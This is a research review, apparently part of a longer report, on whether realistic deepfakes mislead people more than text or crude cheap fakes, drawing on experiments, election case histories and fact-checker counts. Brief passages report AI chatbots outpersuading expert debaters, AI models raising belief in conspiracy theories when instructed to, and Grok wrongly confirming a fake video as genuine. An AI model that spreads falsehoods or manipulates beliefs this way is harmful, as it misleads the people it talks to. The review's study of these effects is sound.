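In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, audio raised accuracy by 24 percentage points over a transcript. In the third, which used computer-generated voices, the gain was only seven points. Part of that drop could be due to the lack of feedback in the third experiment. But computer-generated voices also made fakes harder to spot in the second experiment, where the same people judged both kinds of voice under the same conditions.

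*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) asked 529 people to identify synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Listeners caught 73% of the fakes, with no difference between the languages, and hearing examples first helped only slightly. These listeners knew they were looking for fakes. In Groh and colleagues' fifth experiment, people did not know to look for fakes, and they suspected only 13% of fake audio clips, compared with 9% of genuine ones.

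The sound of a cloned voice may therefore already give listeners almost no useful warning that it is fake. This matters most for telephone calls, such as the Biden robocall, because there is no picture to expose the fake and a poor line can hide faults in the voice. But a voice that raises no suspicion isn't necessarily more convincing than text. Testing that would require a new experiment that presents the same lie as text and as audio from a current voice cloner.

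### Is text becoming more believable than video?

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, published the meta-analysis *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI* in 2026. It pools 60 effects from 24 earlier publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the more recent studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text, while scepticism towards deepfakes and other visual misinformation has grown.

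In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) argue that text is now the more immediate danger. Both work with the panel, Valenzuela as its chief science officer. They write that people often find false machine-generated text more credible than the truth, and that awareness of deepfakes has made the public usefully sceptical of images.

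The trend is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of participants. It comes from comparing studies from different years that used different claims, so it doesn't show how credible the same lie would be as text and as video. Some of the 60 effects concern remedies such as labels and corrections, so fewer can be used to estimate how credibility has changed.

Changes in the test material could produce the same trend even if audiences had not changed. A researcher can get a false article from the newest language model in a minute. A good deepfake has usually taken skill and time, so researchers have had reason to reuse old clips or old tools. Publication adds further delay. Barari and colleagues published their 2020 experiments in a journal in April 2025, and Wegmann and colleagues released a paper on their 2023 experiments in March 2026. Experiments on text may therefore have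 kept up with technology better than experiments on video.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that generative AI changes faster than researchers can study it. They give seven-fingered hands and "Shrimp Jesus" as examples of images that no longer fool people, but current tools can produce more realistic ones. Their article opens with a former French ambassador who shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026.

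Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by measuring how credible people find genuine footage. If audiences have become more sceptical in general, they should also doubt real videos more, whereas if the fakes in experiments are merely outdated, real videos should be as credible as before.

Groh and colleagues' participants recognised about 86% of genuine videos and at least 72% of deepfakes. The viewers in *Synthetic Realities* did worse on both, often mistaking genuine clips for AI-generated ones and missing more than half of the clips generated from a written description. People may have become more suspicious of all video and worse at telling which videos are fake. The comparison is loose because one study used presidents' speeches and the other different kinds of clips.

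If this has happened, credibility ratings for fakes could fall even as fakes become harder to tell apart from real recordings. The lower ratings would then be a poor measure of realism, because crude fakes would lose credibility too.

A more direct test would be to show a new sample Barari and colleagues' 2020 deepfakes, along with versions remade with current tools. If the old clips deceived far fewer than 42% of people, that would mean audiences had changed. If the remade clips deceived many more people than the old ones, outdated material would explain at least part of the trend.

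Another meta-analysis, *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025), covers 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries and links deepfakes to stronger emotions. But the experiments used different kinds of control groups, so the emotions may come from the claims rather than the video. Hameleers and van der Meer held the claims constant and found no difference in emotion between text, images and video.

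### When the text can answer back

The experiments above used text that people read once, such as a transcript or a headline. Language models can now hold a conversation, which can be much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed a policy with an AI model or a human. The AI moved their attitudes by about 13 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about eight.

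If attitudes on that scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the AI's effect was more than 0.4 standard deviations, about four to five times what video added to text in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. The AI outperformed the debaters mainly because it could provide more information. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

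Conversation can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

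These results affect the baseline for measuring uplift. If people who want to spread a lie could use a persuasive chatbot instead of a realistic video, the video may add little or no harm. That comparison makes sense only with a post-AI baseline, because the chatbot is an AI tool. The comparison also assumes that the chatbot can reach the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a video can reach someone scrolling through a feed.

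A lie told in conversation may also spread less. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory greatly improved the posts, but those that promoted one had little effect on them. A video is easier to pass on because the viewer can share the original without explaining it.

### Which results predate current video generators

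None of these comparisons of video with text used the video generators of 2025 or 2026.

| Study | Date of fieldwork or tools | Material | Compared with text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | Autumn 2020 | Deepfakes with a professional actor | Yes |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Spring 2021 | Genuine clips | Yes |
| Groh and colleagues | Tools from 2023 and earlier | Deepfakes of presidential speeches | Yes |
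| Wegmann and colleagues | May to September 2023 | Distorted video and a synthetic presenter | No |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | December 2023 | AI-generated stills and real footage | Yes |
| *Sure Enough to Share?* | Published November 2026 | Clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | No |

The older deepfakes also covered a narrow range of scenes. Groh and colleagues note that their tools worked well for a person already speaking and facing the camera, but that convincingly faking someone moving around or interacting with others required more sophistication. Current generators can produce whole scenes, so a forger could show a crowd outside a closed bank without any footage of the minister, and viewers would have no familiar face or voice to check.

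*Sure Enough to Share?* offers a practical way to match generated videos with human-made ones. The study generated videos on health, environmental and entertainment topics, removed those that did not look realistic, and found human-made footage of similar scenes. It then tested 58 candidate videos on 100 people and used the results to choose 21 matched pairs.

The study compares AI-generated video with human-made video, so it can't show whether either is more convincing than text. Researchers could add that comparison by writing a short post about each scene. They would also need to replace the everyday topics with false claims that someone might want to spread.

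## Experiments comparing polished fakes with crude ones

Only a few experiments have shown people the same lie as both a deepfake and a cheap fake. In most of them, the deepfake was less believable than the cheap fake and did about as much damage. Several of the deepfakes had faults that viewers could see or hear, so these results are weaker evidence about realism than they seem.

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, searched for research published up to April 2024 and found 22 papers on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Most did not compare deepfakes with any other kind of misinformation, and only two compared them with cheap fakes. None examined how a deepfake's technical quality changes its effect.

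### Four versions of one interview

The von der Leyen experiment by Weikmann and colleagues measured credibility, false belief and attitudes in the same people. In April and May 2023, 802 Austrian adults each saw one of four versions of a Facebook post with a clip of up to 25 seconds. All four versions were based on an interview about Christian values that von der Leyen gave to Vatican News.

One group saw the interview with an accurate caption. Another saw the same footage with a caption claiming she had openly admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. The cheap fake and the deepfake also had this false caption, and in both she seemed to say that she welcomed Christian refugees.

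Participants used seven-point scales to rate how credible the post was, how far they agreed that von der Leyen favours giving preference to Christian refugees, and how much integrity she has. The table gives the averages.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Agreement with the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
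| Cheap fake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | about 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The paper gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, which is probably a misprint for 2.73. The intervals it reports for the differences between the deepfake and the other three versions all imply 2.73, as does the whole-sample average.

The deepfake was the least credible version, about half a point below the cheap fake (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98). Participants also tended to recognise which part of the post was fake. Yet people agreed with the false claim significantly more after seeing either fake than after seeing the genuine clip. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether credibility explained the changes in belief and found no significant connection. They caution that an experiment with a single round of questions is only weak evidence that the two are independent.

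### Reading marginal uplift from the results

The deepfake's effect on false belief can be positive or negative, depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Deepfake's effect on agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | +0.54 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | +0.14 |
| Cheap fake | −0.24 |

The deepfake gave people a false belief about a politician, but the crude fake, a re-edited interview, raised the same belief by 0.78 points. The best estimate is that the deepfake added nothing to the false belief beyond what the re-edited interview would have produced.

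That estimate is uncertain. The interval includes a deepfake advantage of up to 0.27 points, about a third of the crude fake's own effect. An advantage that large would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly six percentage points if 30% of people would believe the crude fake. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a serious increase, for which the threshold suggested earlier was five percentage points.

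The interval is wide partly because Weikmann and colleagues corrected for comparing every pair of versions. If they had planned only to compare the deepfake with the cheap fake, the same data would have given an upper limit of about 0.14 points, or three percentage points. This is another reason to name one main comparison in advance.

In the results for attitudes, the deepfake significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity compared with the genuine clip, and the cheap fake did not. This doesn't show that the deepfake did more damage than the cheap fake, because the difference between the two fakes was only 0.21 points and was not significant. If the interval for that difference is as wide as the one for the difference between the deepfake and the genuine clip, the deepfake could have done from a quarter of a point less damage than the cheap fake to two thirds of a point more.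 The experiment therefore leaves more room for a harmful effect of deepfakes on attitudes than on false belief.

In an unplanned analysis, people with stronger anti-immigration views rated von der Leyen lower after the deepfake, perhaps because she seemed to be welcoming refugees at all, so some of the damage may not have come from the lie.

The false caption alone raised agreement with the claim by 0.40 points, about half as much as the cheap fake did, but the increase was not significant. Some people may have missed the caption. Participants were asked whether the post contained the claim that only Christian refugees were welcome, and those who saw the genuine footage with the false caption averaged 3.60 out of 7, compared with 4.03 for the cheap fake and 4.22 for the deepfake. A false claim may be more persuasive when spoken partly because people are more likely to notice it, and a crude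 edit can get it noticed as well as a polished one.

### A phone app and an imitator

Weikmann and colleagues used the phone app Reface to change von der Leyen's lip movements and hired a professional imitator for the voice. They call the result decent but not flawless. The experiment therefore tests what someone with a phone and a good mimic could gain from AI in 2023. It corresponds to comparing the cheap fake with the ordinary deepfake in the savings experiment proposed earlier, and it does not show how the best available deepfake would do.

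A better deepfake would probably be more credible. Weikmann and colleagues cite two studies in which high-quality deepfakes were no less credible than genuine video. But even the genuine clip scored only 3.78 for credibility, below the middle of the scale. If a flawless deepfake reached that score, it would be about one point more credible than the phone-app version but only half a point more credible than the cheap fake. If false belief depends as little on credibility as it seemed to in this experiment, that half point might not mislead many more people. Weikmann and colleagues think higher quality might also strengthen the misperception, but their data can't show whether it would.

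Viewers may also give a fake a low credibility rating without realising that it is fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, asked 601 people to explain their reactions to three political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible one mostly blamed the politician's insincerity. Such viewers may well think that the politician really said the words and was lying. If a survey asks whether a post is "factually correct", as the Austrian one did, their answers will look like doubts about whether the video is real.

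### Other comparisons with crude fakes

*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers, also found deepfakes less credible than cheap fakes with a similar anti-immigration message. Neither kind of video was more credible than the same disinformation in writing. According to Ching and colleagues, AI experts and a professional voice actor helped make the deepfakes, so amateur production can't explain the whole pattern.

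The comparison between cheap fakes and deepfakes is less reliable than the comparison with text. The paper reports two experiments in which participants saw cheap fakes and deepfakes "respectively", which suggests that each experiment tested one technique. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see either a cheap fake or a deepfake, and the two samples may have differed in other ways.

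A text group in each experiment can partly solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheap fake scores 3.4 for credibility and text scores 3.5 in one sample, while the deepfake scores 2.8 and text scores 3.0 in the other. The cheap fake is then 0.1 points less credible than text, and the deepfake 0.2 points less. Of the 0.6-point gap between the fakes, 0.5 points would reflect a more sceptical deepfake sample and only 0.1 points would reflect the technique.

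*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (Hameleers and colleagues, 2025) also tested crude fakes, but without any deepfakes. It reports online experiments with 874 and 733 people on visual material taken out of context. Edited videos were no more credible than text or still images. But crude fakes that other users seemed to endorse did mislead people and damage the politicians they targeted. Someone with a small budget might therefore gain more from buying fake endorsements than from making the fake more realistic. An experiment on realism should show the same number of likes and approving comments under every version.

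In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) compared text, cheap fakes and deepfakes in an experiment with 2,085 people. The fakes implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Cheap fake and deepfake videos both did substantial damage to people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and to their voting intentions, but text-only fakes did not.

A deepfake did much more harm than text but seems to have done little more than a cheap fake. Using several scandals makes the result less likely to depend on one odd clip.

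The text's failure is surprising because Barari and colleagues found deepfakes about as credible as text. One possible reason is that Dan's politician was fictitious. People who already have an opinion of Elizabeth Warren may interpret a scandal in light of it whatever the format, whereas a video of a stranger provides most of what they know about that person. If so, the advantage of video should be larger for local candidates and private individuals than for national leaders.

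Dan found that both techniques did damage, but showing that they did equal damage would require an equivalence test. If each person judged one fake and the researchers divided the sample into four equal groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. Genuine political advertisements shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations more than their transcripts did, so the experiment could have missed a deepfake advantage twice as large.

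The clearest evidence that deepfakes have more effect than cruder fakes is about sharing. Ching and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Saifuddin Ahmed and Hui Wen Chua in which people reported stronger intentions to share deepfakes than cheap fakes or fake audio. The researchers used a deepfake from the campaign group RepresentUS instead of making matched versions. If the result holds for real sharing, deepfakes would also reach more people.

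### When only the quality changes

Wegmann and colleagues, who changed only a presenter's face and voice, found that neither replacement alone lowered credibility significantly, but the two together did.

The share of viewers who thought someone had digitally altered the video rose from 14% for the genuine recording to 32% with the synthetic voice, 42% with the synthetic face and 54% with both. A forger who can perfect only the face may therefore still reduce suspicion.

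Replacing both reduced credibility by about half a standard deviation. The gap between the deepfake and the genuine clip of von der Leyen was similar, at 0.63, although the videos had little else in common.

The presenter's script was accurate, so this experiment tested the effect of flaws on credibility rather than on false belief. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question but offers a hint about belief. The researchers generated two videos from one script, in which a witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run. The synthetic witness had a British accent in one video and an Indian accent in the other. The researchers expected their British participants to find the Indian accent less credible.

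The opposite happened. Participants thought the version with the Indian accent was less likely to be a deepfake, by about a third of a standard deviation, and rated the politician's guilt about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice faults in a synthetic voice more easily when they know the accent well.

If they are right, making a deepfake's flaws less noticeable made its accusation more convincing, so realism affects belief. But the accent could also have influenced people in other ways. For example, some participants may have tried not to seem prejudiced against the witness.

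*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) directly compared high-quality fakes with poorer ones, but it measured detection and had about 24 participants. Viewers took longer to judge the harder fakes than the easier ones, and could not reliably tell fake videos from real ones. That fits the idea that quality makes fakes harder to detect, but the study doesn't show what the viewers would have believed as a result.

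Weikmann and colleagues rely on a 2018 paper by the psychologist Robert Nash, *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, for the point that even badly doctored photographs can distort memory. Nash studied both believable and unbelievable photographs, so his research includes the crude baseline that studies of convincing forgeries leave out.

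So far, there is little sign that realism makes fakes much better at creating false memories. Ching and colleagues describe two studies in which false photographs created no more false memories than simple written stories did. In a more recent experiment, people watched deepfaked film clips that put famous actors in roles the actors had never played. Some participants later remembered seeing these films, but plain text descriptions created false memories just as effectively.

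### Fakes that viewers know to be fake

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments to test whether a clear warning prevents nearly all the harm from a fake, as it would if the fake misled only people who took it for genuine. Two experiments used the fictional official who admits taking a bribe, and one used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The table shows how many people in the second and third experiments judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

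| What people saw | Official and the bribe | Influencer and the meat |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording, no warning | 90% | 83% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 47% | 56% |
| Recording with the confession masked by noise | 10% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of those who received it still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 53% did, compared with 12% of people who saw the masked recording. Even among participants who accepted that the video was fake, 45% to 54% used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

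Without a warning, both deepfakes worked about as well as genuine recordings of the same confession. The groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the study could have missed moderate differences. If the similarity is real, making these particular deepfakes more realistic would have given a forger almost no advantage.

The experiments can't show how much a forger gains from using a deepfake instead of text or a crude fake, because no participants read the confession or saw a crude version of it. The masked recording removes the accusation entirely, so comparing it with the deepfake measures the effect of the whole lie. Realism would have added almost nothing if a crude edit had also led 85% of people to judge the official guilty, but a great deal if the crude edit had led only 40% to do so.

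Misinformation in forms other than video can also keep affecting people's judgements after a clear correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and Spearing and colleagues cite many earlier studies that found it. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event. If the official did not take a bribe, people have no other story about him, so they return to the false one.

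Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that putting a fake video within a fictional story may have confused participants about the task. Participants might reasonably have judged a character by what happens on screen, as they would when watching a film. But their written explanations showed no sign of this confusion.

Spearing and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,250 people in each of two experiments. The labelled deepfake of the witness still raised ratings of the politician's guilt. In the second experiment, some people also heard a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with past fraud convictions. The voiceover and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

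The control group in both experiments read a briefing about the crash and saw no video, so no group received the accusation only as text. The briefing already included a written statement from another witness, so the researchers could have created a text-only group by adding one sentence that named the politician.

Fakes that are labelled and disbelieved can also damage real politicians. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Hameleers and three colleagues, published in 2026. The study followed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands for a week. Some watched a genuine political address, while others watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters or the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigration.

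People found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters and had mostly faded by the end of the week, the opposite of what the sleeper effect would predict. Among Americans, seeing the video twice lowered opinions further without making the video more believable. A forger could therefore do more harm by repeating a fake, without making it more realistic.

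Among Hameleers's participants, fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, though, a fact-check greatly reduced or even eliminated the damage. The results may differ because a fact-check works by removing a false belief, and few of Hameleers's participants held one. Their reaction may have been closer to discomfort at seeing a favourite politician say something repellent, even in a forgery.

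Petrova does not describe a group that read the same words or saw a crude edit. The genuine speeches also had different content, so the drop in support combines the effects of the words and the video. A written report that Pelosi sympathised with the rioters might also have reduced her support.

Platforms and lawmakers often want labels specifically for AI-generated media. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images with 7,579 Americans. On average, labels reduced belief in the images' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, a label that only described the image as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as one that called it manipulated. Labels that mentioned only AI also had little effect on whether people said they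 would engage with the post.

Wittenberg and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled versions of the same images, so they could measure the benefit of a label but not how much harm AI adds. A rule that covers only AI content would leave the re-edited interview and the old photograph of a bank queue without a warning. Spearing and colleagues cite research in which labels on some misleading posts led people to assume that unlabelled posts were accurate, though other studies found that warnings lowered trust in everything.

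In the invented savings experiment, the best deepfake misled 29% of people and the cheap fake 26%. Suppose labeling the deepfake cut its figure to 22%, while leaving the cheap fake unlabeled raised its figure to 27%. The deepfake would then be five percentage points less effective than the cheap fake, so a well-informed liar would cut interviews instead of making deepfakes.

Researchers could measure how much harm realism adds by showing separate groups the same false claim as text, a crude fake or a deepfake, each with and without a warning that the content is false. If about the same amount of false belief remained after the warning in all three formats, realism would explain little of the continued influence of labelled deepfakes. If much more false belief remained after the deepfake than after the crude fake, realism would be adding harm that the warning didn't prevent.

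## Learning from case histories and counts of fakes

Case histories and counts of fakes show what deceivers choose to make and what happens to it outside the laboratory. In several records of the 2024 elections, crude fakes far outnumbered AI fakes. AI's share has probably grown since then, although miscaptioned videos still outnumbered AI images in one count from the first two weeks of the 2026 Iran war. A well-documented case can suggest whether a fake had to be realistic to have its effect, but neither cases nor counts measure how much harm realism adds.

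### Five questions to ask about a case

The same questions work for crude fakes and sophisticated ones.

1. What did someone make, and how? The answer should separate the technique from the claim, the caption and the source.
2. Who believed it? A public figure who shares a clip and later takes it down is good evidence of one believer. Shares and comments are weaker evidence, because people also share things they doubt or find funny.
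3. How far did it spread, and who spread it? View counts can include people who scrolled past and people who already knew the clip was fake.
4. How quickly did someone correct it, and did the correction reach the same people?
5. Would a cruder version have done the same?

Only the last question concerns marginal uplift, and evaluators can't answer it directly from any record. They can sometimes compare a realistic fake with a crude one that made the same claim in the same week. Otherwise, they have to work out what made the fake effective. If it worked because of its timing or source, a crude fake could have had the same advantage. When the fake is already crude, evaluators can ask whether a more realistic version would have done more harm.

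Well-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember fakes that worked unusually well or failed unusually badly. They are better evidence of how fakes can work than of how often fakes succeed.

### Cheap fakes with genuine faces

In May 2019, someone slowed footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to about three quarters of its original speed, so that she seemed to slur her words. One copy drew more than two million views on Facebook within days. Journalists quickly identified the edit, and Facebook reduced the video's distribution but did not remove it. Many commenters wrote as if Pelosi had been drunk, though some may have had a low enough opinion of her to say so anyway.

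The Pelosi video is evidence that a realistic fake can be made without AI. The face, the voice and the words were all Pelosi's own, so a deepfake could hardly have been more realistic. People often cite the video as proof that a fake doesn't need to be realistic, but it is weaker evidence for that.

Someone also slowed down a recording of a Kamala Harris speech during the 2024 presidential campaign, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. By then anyone could clone a voice for about a dollar, as the Biden robocall showed, and could have made Harris appear to say something scandalous. The person who slowed the speech may not have known how to do that, or may have thought slurred words were damaging enough and easier to believe.

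A second video from that campaign used actors to accuse Harris of involvement in a hit-and-run. Microsoft attributed it to a Russian group that it calls Storm-1516. If Microsoft is right, the makers probably had the money and skill to use AI, but chose actors instead. The accusation came from a supposed victim whom no viewer could recognise, so the makers did not need to imitate anyone's face or voice.

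Repeating Spearing and colleagues' hit-and-run experiments with a human actor reading the script would show how much less effective a forger's synthetic witness is than an actor.

The clip of Rahul Gandhi with "not" cut out also used a genuine face and voice. Its weak point was the jump cuts, which an attentive viewer could notice. A deepfake could have avoided the cuts, but the forger would have had to imitate a voice that many Indian voters know well. Anyone who found the full speech could show that the clip was false.

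But a correction may not reach the people who see the fake. Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024) describes a mislabelled video in which Mallikarjun Kharge, the president of Gandhi's party, seemed to promise Hindus' wealth to Muslims. Fact-checkers had debunked it, but a copy with 43,000 views on X still carried no warning.

Pratik Sinha of the Indian fact-checking site Alt News told Context that people recognise AI videos of dead leaders as propaganda, but are more likely to believe a mislabelled or selectively cut clip. That comparison is biased against AI videos, because viewers know that a dead leader can't have recorded a new speech. A deepfake of a living politician saying something plausible would be a better test.

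### A surrender video and a recording before a vote

On 16 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. It showed him telling soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly and the voice was too deep. The government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelenskyy posted a genuine video the same day to deny it. There is little sign that soldiers or the public believed the fake.

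The fake may have failed because of its visible faults, but the warning and the quick denial might have stopped a flawless version too. The hackers also put a false surrender message in the channel's news ticker. This message is close to the cruder version in the fifth question, and it seems to have failed as well. We can therefore learn little about realism from this case, because strong defences can make a good fake and a bad one equally harmless.

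Defences were weaker in Slovakia. In an audio recording that spread online two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. But Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made the denial harder to spread.

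Progressive Slovakia came second, about five percentage points behind the winner. The race was already close, so this result does not show that the recording caused the loss. Asking voters afterwards whether they had heard the recording wouldn't show this either, because the party's opponents were probably more likely to hear it. People who had heard it would therefore have voted differently from people who hadn't, even if it had changed nobody's mind.

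A crude fake, such as a forged email about vote rigging, would have been just as hard to rebut during the silence, though it would have lacked the apparent proof of two familiar voices. Two good impersonators could have supplied that proof without AI. As with the Biden robocall, AI may have made the recording easier to produce but no more convincing than a human performance.

### Two false videos of Tel Aviv

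The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. Two false videos from the following days are nearly a matched pair. On 1 March, someone on X posted a video of a huge explosion with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV. THANK YOU IRAN!" PolitiFact identified it as footage of a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin, China. On 3 March, another user posted an AI-generated video of missiles falling on the Tel Aviv skyline. According to HonestReporting (2026), an advocacy group that monitors coverage of Israel, the AI-generated video drew millions of views and fooled a former French ambassador to Israel.

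The Tianjin footage shows a real explosion at a Chinese warehouse, while the AI video seems to show Tel Aviv. France's embassy is in Tel Aviv, so the ambassador presumably knew the skyline and might have rejected the Tianjin footage. Of the cases described here, this is the one in which AI most plausibly deceived someone whom a cruder fake would not have. But the AI video may have been more convincing because it showed the right place rather than because it looked more like a genuine recording.

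An evaluator could test this on a larger scale by finding accounts that posted both AI videos and old footage of the war, then comparing the views and shares each kind received within each account. Comparing posts from different accounts would be misleading, because an account with a million followers can get many views for any clip.

The crude version was easy to reuse. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) reports that people had already miscaptioned the Tianjin clip after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and passed it off as Tel Aviv in October 2024. Reuse also makes a clip easier to debunk, because a reverse image search can find earlier copies.

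Some of the people who made AI videos of Tel Aviv were open about it. Malashenko (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, traced one viral clip to an account that had disclosed its use of AI. AAP's *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* describes an Instagram user who admitted that a missile clip was AI-generated, and a Facebook user who shared it with the claim that someone had "verified" it. The people who passed these clips off as real added false captions to someone else's video, as others did with the Tianjin footage. They needed no AI skills, but AI had given them more clips to choose from.

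Corrections did not always work. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in at least 300 posts, according to the News Agency of Nigeria. When some users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the video was genuine, it often wrongly answered yes.

### What fact-checkers counted in 2024

Case histories can't show how common each technique is, so researchers also count fakes. The best-known counts from 2024 all found that AI accounted for a small share. The Knight First Amendment Institute's study cites the News Literacy Project, an educational organisation, whose record of misinformation about the US election showed cheap fakes to be seven times as common as AI-generated content. One Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio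 was more than twenty to one.

Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, told Context that "maybe 1%" of the content the team had seen was AI-generated. This figure is harder to compare with the others because it seems to cover viral content in general, much of which may not have been fake. A ratio of seven to one, by contrast, means that AI accounts for 12.5% of the two kinds of fake combined, and a ratio of twenty to one means just under 5%.

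Reports to a tip line are some evidence that the Indian pattern was not just a result of what fact-checkers happened to notice. An alliance of Indian fact-checkers launched the line with Meta, which owns WhatsApp, to combat AI-generated misinformation. But Pamposh Raina of the alliance's Deepfakes Analysis Unit said that most of the items had been made with simple methods, though some had an AI element. The public may have reported too few of the best deepfakes because it could not recognise them.

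### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The most useful recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network whose fact-checkers report each month how many of their articles concern content made or altered with AI. EDMO (2025) described October's share of 12% as a record, and EDMO (2026) reported another record in December.

| Month | Fact-checking articles | Articles on AI content | Share |
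|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |

The February figure was three points lower than January's, according to EDMO (2026). In March, when 39% of all the articles concerned the Iran war, the share returned to January's record, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). The Portuguese broadcaster RTP reports in *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026) that the share fell in April and May, then rose in June and July.

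For every article on AI content, the network published about seven on other false claims in October, four in March and between five and six in June. These ratios aren't directly comparable with the News Literacy Project's ratio of seven to one, because EDMO's other articles also cover written rumours, invented quotations and false statistics. If the network counted only pictures and videos, AI's share would probably be higher.

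AI content's share of fact-checking articles can also rise without an increase in AI fakes. Fact-checkers wrote 210 articles about AI content in October and again in June, but the share was three percentage points higher in June because they wrote fewer articles about other content. Not all the AI content was a serious attempt to mislead, either. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes June's increase mostly to a craze for AI videos of football fans, often sexualised ones.

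AI accounts for a larger share of fakes in counts that focus on the Iran war or on March 2026. By 13 March, Full Fact had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images about the conflict. Of the 17 posts it had fact-checked in detail, ten used genuine footage or pictures with a false claim, and seven used fabricated images or video.

ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found AI in 313 (33%) of 943 false claims that fact-checkers around the world reviewed in March. The most common type of claim was still old media in a new context. The project collects claims through a Google database and sorts them with Google's AI model Gemini, so its figures depend on how accurately Gemini sorts them.

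In *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) report that false claims also shifted during the war, from misrepresented photographs and videos towards AI-generated imagery. They had recorded 169 false claims for the company NewsGuard by 13 November 2026.

Some other figures show that the number of AI fakes has grown, but not whether their share of all fakes has grown. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that in a review of 1,294 fact-checks by the Brazilian agency Lupa, 81.2% of the cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026. Without a matching figure for crude fakes, we can't tell whether AI fakes have displaced them.

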